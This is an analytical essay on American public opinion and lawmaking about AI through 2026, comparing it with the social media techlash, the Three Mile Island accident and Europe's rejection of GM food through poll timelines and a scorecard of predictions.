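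In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a lighter version, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Experts and one state senator, Scott Wiener, drove both California bills. That December New York passed its own law, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's.

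California's law on companion chatbots is the best example of an incident leading to AI legislation. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Megan Garcia campaigned for it, and Newsom signed it 12 months after she sued. Nobody polled Californians about chatbots before and after the lawsuit, so the evidence that the case mattered is her part in the campaign.

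Companies have tried to stop the states from making such rules. Brookings describes a proposal in Congress in May 2025 to override state AI laws for ten years. It notes that Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, told Congress that month that regulation wasn't needed. The House passed the proposal as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July, after governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, mainly out of concern for their own states' power. Most voters had probably never heard of the proposal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web, the draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety campaigners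 complained.

Technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026, after warnings from inside the industry that summer. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Trump had called such warnings a "hoax", ABC News reports, and after the meeting he said the executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

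The public favoured something stronger than the accord. In a Quinnipiac poll that ended two days before the signing, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But demand for regulation had been high and steady for months, so it can't explain the accord's timing. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown that month and Trump's preference for a deal over a law explain the timing better. The election five weeks later may also have made a White House ceremony more attractive. Companies had made voluntary promises to President Biden in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office. The new commitments could disappear as easily unless Congress writes them into law.

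## How far the social media record predicts opinion on AI

The public was worried about AI before most journalists were. People who cite the techlash as a precedent for AI usually assume a different order, in which the press turns against a technology first, the public follows, and laws come last, as mostly happened with social media.

### How long each step took for social media

This table counts months from the US election of 8 November 2016, which technology journalists treat as the start of the techlash. Where Gallup's yearly August poll is the only evidence of when a change happened, the table gives a range.

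| Step | Date | Months after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals dominate coverage of technology companies | During 2017 | 2 to 14 |
| Internet industry's rating has not yet fallen | August 2017 | 9 |
| Rating falls | Between August 2017 and August 2018 | 9 to 21 |
| First US laws: FOSTA, then California's privacy act | April and June 2018 | 17 and 20 |
| Negative views outnumber positive ones | Between August 2020 and August 2021 | 45 to 57 |
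| EU adopts the Digital Services Act | October 2022 | 71 |
| Juries find against Meta | March 2026 | 112 |
| General federal law on privacy or children's accounts | None by December 2026 | More than 120 |

The rating fell from 59% in the first week of August 2017 to 45% a year later, and the drop could have come at any time in between. The midpoint of that period is 15 months after the election, so the true lag could be up to six months longer or shorter. The lag would be at most 11 months if people were reacting to Facebook's disclosure of the Russian advertisements in September 2017, and at most five if they were reacting to the Cambridge Analytica reports. Those reports did not cause the drop if the rating had already fallen when they came out.

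Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. A change of less than about eight points could be chance, so a steady decline of four points a year would take two years to show, and the safest description of the August 2017 poll is that the rating had not fallen. Gallup found that Republicans, who had become much more cheerful about the economy, produced most of that summer's gains across all industries. Those gains could have hidden an early loss of favour among other people, but Democrats, who had the most reason to blame Facebook for the election, rated the computer industry significantly higher than in 2016.

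### The same table for AI

The natural starting point for AI is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | 19 before |
| Worried Americans outnumber excited ones by two to one (Pew) | November 2021 | 12 before |
| Concern rises by 14 points (Pew) | Between December 2022 and August 2023 | 0 to 8 |
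| News coverage still mostly neutral to positive | November 2023 | 12 |
| AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| California's laws on large AI models and companion chatbots | September and October 2025 | 34 |
| More under-30s think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys | About 29 to 41 |
| Opposition to local data centres rises by 12 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Between February and July 2026 | 39 to 44 |
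| New York pauses large data centres | July 2026 | 43 |
| General federal law on AI | None by December 2026 | 48 |

Concern about AI rose within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, while the internet industry's rating took at least nine months to fall after the 2016 election. These periods start at different stages, because only the first begins with a product launch. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and negative views of the internet industry first outnumbered positive ones almost 15 years later. With AI, more people were worried than excited a year before ChatGPT launched.

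Some of that gap arises because the polls measure different things, since people can be concerned about a product they like. Even so, the internet industry's rating was 60% in 2015, and no major poll has found AI that popular with Americans.

Polls on AI give more precise dates for changes in opinion than polls on social media did. Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 ended within four months of each other, and Governor Hochul paused data centres while the second was still under way. A yearly poll would have left the order of those events unclear.

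California took 34 months to pass its two AI laws, longer than the 20 months it took to pass its privacy act.

### Marking the predictions

In November 2022, an analyst who knew the history of the techlash well but had seen no polls on AI would probably have predicted a long period of approval, followed by a scandal that ended it, a split between the parties, and then slow lawmaking. She might also have predicted that people would keep using AI throughout.

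| Prediction | What happened with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long period of approval | Worry outnumbered excitement from Pew's first survey | Wrong |
| A scandal turns opinion | Concern jumped after a popular launch and expert warnings; no single event explains the souring since mid-2025 | Wrong for 2023, undecided since |
| The parties divide | Democrats are more concerned, by 7 points, but both parties want rules | Undecided |
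| Law comes slowly | Congress has passed no general law; two governors paused data centres within months | Right for Congress, wrong for data centres |
| Use keeps growing | The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% in three years | Right |

The prediction about approval was partly right, since the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025. But even in 2025, most chose the middle answer, and few thought AI did more good than harm.

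The prediction about the parties is the hardest to judge. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but 40% of Republicans and only 4% of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling AI. The poll drew its sample from web panels, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but a 36-point gap in approval is unlikely to be an accident. Republicans and Democrats had likewise agreed that social media companies were too powerful but disagreed about what to do. On some questions, the parties have also moved closer together. Gallup found that Republicans still trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other group did in 2026, but their trust had fallen the most, from 41% to 35%.

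The scorecard also overstates the techlash's value as a guide. "Law comes slowly" was a safe forecast for Congress on almost any subject, and people rarely stop using a useful free product because they dislike its maker. The predictions specific to the techlash did worse.

### Why AI might behave differently

AI has much less goodwill to lose than the internet industry had in 2015. In the NBC News poll of early March, AI's net rating was minus 20, ahead of only the Democratic Party at minus 22 and Iran at minus 53 (Fortune, 2026). The internet industry's net rating was minus 5 when it turned negative in August 2021 (Gallup, 2021). NBC polled registered voters and Gallup polled all adults, but differences in wording and sampling probably explain only part of the 15-point gap. A collapse like the internet industry's after 2015 is therefore unlikely for AI in the United States. Changes in how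 strongly people feel about AI and whether they vote on it would now be more informative than changes in its net rating.

Worry about job losses played little part in the techlash, and losing jobs to technology ranked last among the worries that Gallup and Knight Foundation listed in 2019. In 2026, Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. The share of adults under 30 who expected it to create more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Culpepper and Thelen argue that platforms are hard to regulate because millions of consumers value them, but people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to want it regulated even if they find it useful.

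AI also takes up space in towns, which social media never visibly did. Someone who disliked Facebook in 2018 could delete the app or write to Congress, but a resident who dislikes a data centre can attend a planning meeting and vote against the councillor who approved it. This best explains why politicians reacted to data centres within months and have moved so slowly on everything else. Opposition to data centres is weaker evidence of opinion on AI itself, since most opponents object to the water, power and noise.

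Warnings from AI's own makers could either soften or worsen the public's reaction when something serious goes wrong, and nobody can say which is likelier until it does. The most damaging social media scandals involved proof that a company knew of a harm and hid it. Such proof would be less shocking about companies whose chief executives have publicly warned that their products could be catastrophic. But if one of those harms occurred, the companies could not plausibly claim that bad actors had surprised them, which was the standard defence of social media companies during the techlash.

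### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pollsters had asked about nuclear power for years and kept asking the same questions afterwards, so the accident shows the effect of a single event more clearly than any scandal of the techlash. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following nine months. The polling firm Harris asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants.

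| When | Supporters' lead over opponents, in points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support recovered as the accident left the headlines, then dipped again when a commission of inquiry published its report in late October. A poll taken only each August, like Gallup's on industries, would have shown a modest fall and missed the near-tie in the spring and the opponents' brief lead in the autumn. The internet industry's rating could have swung just as widely around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal without Gallup's August poll showing it.

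People overstated how much the accident had changed their opinions. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports a poll taken after the accident in which 42% said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and as many said it had not affected their opinion. By January, however, the share opposed to new plants had risen by only 7 points. The share who thought plants were "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and April 1979, to 30%.

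By October 1978, before the accident, 56% opposed having a plant in their community and 35% were in favour. A poll soon after the accident found virtually the same result. People have also objected to data centres without a disaster to prompt them.

Accounts of the following decade conflict. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes majority support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which also reports an analysis by Rosa, says that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in parallel with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti (2021), in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, dates the loss of support to 1982 and attributes it to the end of the energy crisis, after which people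 saw no need for new plants. Bisconti advised the nuclear industry and had reason to play down accidents, but her account and IEEE Spectrum's agree that the lasting turn came a few years after Three Mile Island and that events outside the industry contributed to it.

American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the public turned against nuclear power. They ordered none between 1978 and the time Rosa was writing, so the last order came before the accident, when most people still favoured new plants. The accident's effect on opinion, however, lasted for decades. In March 2019, Gallup found Americans split 49% to 49% on using nuclear energy.

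An AI accident might well follow the same course, with a sharp reaction, a partial recovery within months, and a lasting effect that depends on whether people think they need the technology. Polls taken only in the first weeks would overestimate the lasting change. Question wording would matter too. Resources found that opposition to new nuclear plants could shift by 40 points depending on how much the question assured people that the plants were safe.

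### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) food is a good test of whether distrust can spread from one subject to another. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that Europeans had become less confident in food safety because of a series of scares, including mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. Consumers were wary of GM food partly because of what other food producers and regulators had done.

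Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, compares large surveys from 1996 and 1999. He asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and kept only people whose answers fit one of three common patterns, a group he called the "decided public". Opponents made up 39% of this group in 1996 and 53% in 1999.

Few people became opponents despite that rise. Opponents grew only from 20% to 24% of everyone surveyed, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%, so the decided public shrank from 52% to 45%. Most of the change therefore came from people who stopped supporting GM food without joining its consistent opponents. American opinion of AI moved differently after 2025, when people with no opinion were making up their minds and mostly becoming critics.

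The surveys also give only a rough date for the change. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, places the later survey in November 1999, so opinion could have moved at any time in about three years. During that period scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, and British supermarkets withdrew GM products. According to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology, the EU authorised no more GM products from October 1998, 13 months before the survey that recorded the opposition, and in June 1999 ministers from five countries said they would suspend approvals until there were rules on labelling.

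Governments and shops may have helped create the distrust they were responding to. The supermarkets acted mainly to protect their competitive position, but people in Gaskell's focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation of their fears. One said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." A governor who pauses data centres could similarly create distrust among residents who had not thought much about them.

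The backlash also changed a law that was already being revised. The Ecologic Institute found that officials and industry began revising the EU's directive on releasing GM organisms in the early 1990s because they thought it hurt competitiveness. The version adopted in 2001 was significantly stricter than the original. Snowden's disclosures had much the same effect on the GDPR. Public concern has not yet had that effect on the AI Act, whose main duties the EU has postponed.

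Distrust of GM food did not spread to technology in general. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of Europeans who thought biotechnology would improve their lives fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, then recovered to 52% by 2005. Support for GM food did not recover with it, and 58% of the decided public opposed GM food in 2005. According to the survey team, Europeans supported gene therapy even though they considered it risky, because it might cure diseases, while GM food offered shoppers nothing they wanted.

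This distinction fits AI well. Most people who use chatbots think they benefit from them, so chatbots resemble gene therapy, whose risks many people will tolerate. A data centre resembles GM food, because its neighbours bear the burdens and see few benefits.

### Three readings of the AI record

Americans may have transferred their distrust of Facebook and Google to AI, which some of the same companies make. The European food scares show that distrust can transfer in this way. Such a transfer would explain why trust in businesses' use of AI was already low when Gallup first asked about it in 2023, and why young adults, who have the least confidence in large technology companies, have soured on AI the most.

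The timing fits less well, because the recent fall in confidence in large technology companies (Gallup, 2026) began after 2024, well after concern about AI jumped. AI may be damaging the companies' reputation at least as much as their reputation is damaging opinion of AI. People have also not turned against the whole industry. Americans still rate computer companies highly in Gallup's polls, and GlobeScan's *Technology, Computers, and AI* reports that the technology sector remains among the best regarded worldwide, though its lead is shrinking and views of AI are more polarised.

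AI does not seem to be simply repeating the techlash at higher speed. A faster cycle should still have the same order, but concern about AI rose while coverage was still friendly, and European officials had proposed a law even earlier. The lawsuits did come faster. Families and states took 17 years from Facebook's public opening to bring the large cases over harm to teenagers, while Megan Garcia sued Character.AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Expectations of harm from AI also eased for two years and then worsened, like a short version of the internet industry's rise and fall.

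AI may instead be a different kind of case, in which people are reacting to lost jobs, loss of human control and construction in their towns rather than to privacy breaches and false news. In 2025 Gallup found adults evenly divided over whether AI is a normal step in technology or a new kind of threat to society. The two cases overlap on privacy, which is one of the areas where Americans expect AI to do the most harm.

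Inherited distrust is the best explanation of AI's poor starting point, and the differences in kind better explain the fears about jobs and the speed of the reaction to data centres. The idea of a faster repeat has the least support. But these judgements rest on comparisons between separate polls, and better data could overturn them:

- Pollsters could re-interview people who rated technology companies before November 2022. If distrust carried over, those who disliked the companies then should be AI's critics now, even after allowing for age, party and general distrust of institutions.
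- An experiment could describe the same AI product to random groups and change only its maker, for example Meta, a new company or a university. A large gap would point to inherited distrust, and a small one to worries about AI itself.
- Monthly polls, together with measurements of how the tone of AI coverage has changed within each topic since 2023, could show whether critical news now precedes changes in opinion, as it did in the techlash.
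- An open question asking critics of AI for their reasons would show how many mention jobs or control and how many repeat the old complaints about social media.

### Forecasts of a backlash

The forecasters who did best had thought about what might worry people instead of relying on the latest poll. In the 1970s Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in American nuclear development, called public acceptance "the most serious question now facing nuclear energy". Supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one at the time, according to Resources. Anti-nuclear campaigners overestimated how much Three Mile Island would change opinion in 1979. They expected it to win the public over, but three months after the accident the share of people who sympathised with them had risen by only 4 points.

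Forecasts about AI have likewise been right about the direction and wrong about the details. In his 2023 book *Techlash*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand regulation. Most Americans now want more regulation of AI, but Congress has not provided it.

Brookings made its forecast in May 2025, just before opinion of AI began to worsen. But the article listed false answers, misuse of data, cyberattacks and biased facial recognition as the likely grievances, and did not mention jobs or electricity bills. Adrian Wooldridge similarly predicted the techlash in 2013 but missed most of its causes.

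The most specific forecast comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI. In *The growing AI backlash*, he recalls predicting about a year earlier that the backlash would be a major factor in the 2028 presidential election. He added that it was already splitting both parties and might affect the midterms. He listed unwanted data centres among the grievances, and candidates in both parties changed their positions on them in 2026, but the evidence that data centres decided many races is weak. His main prediction remains open. A fair test would be whether AI is still a top-two issue for only about 6% of voters when the presidential campaign begins.
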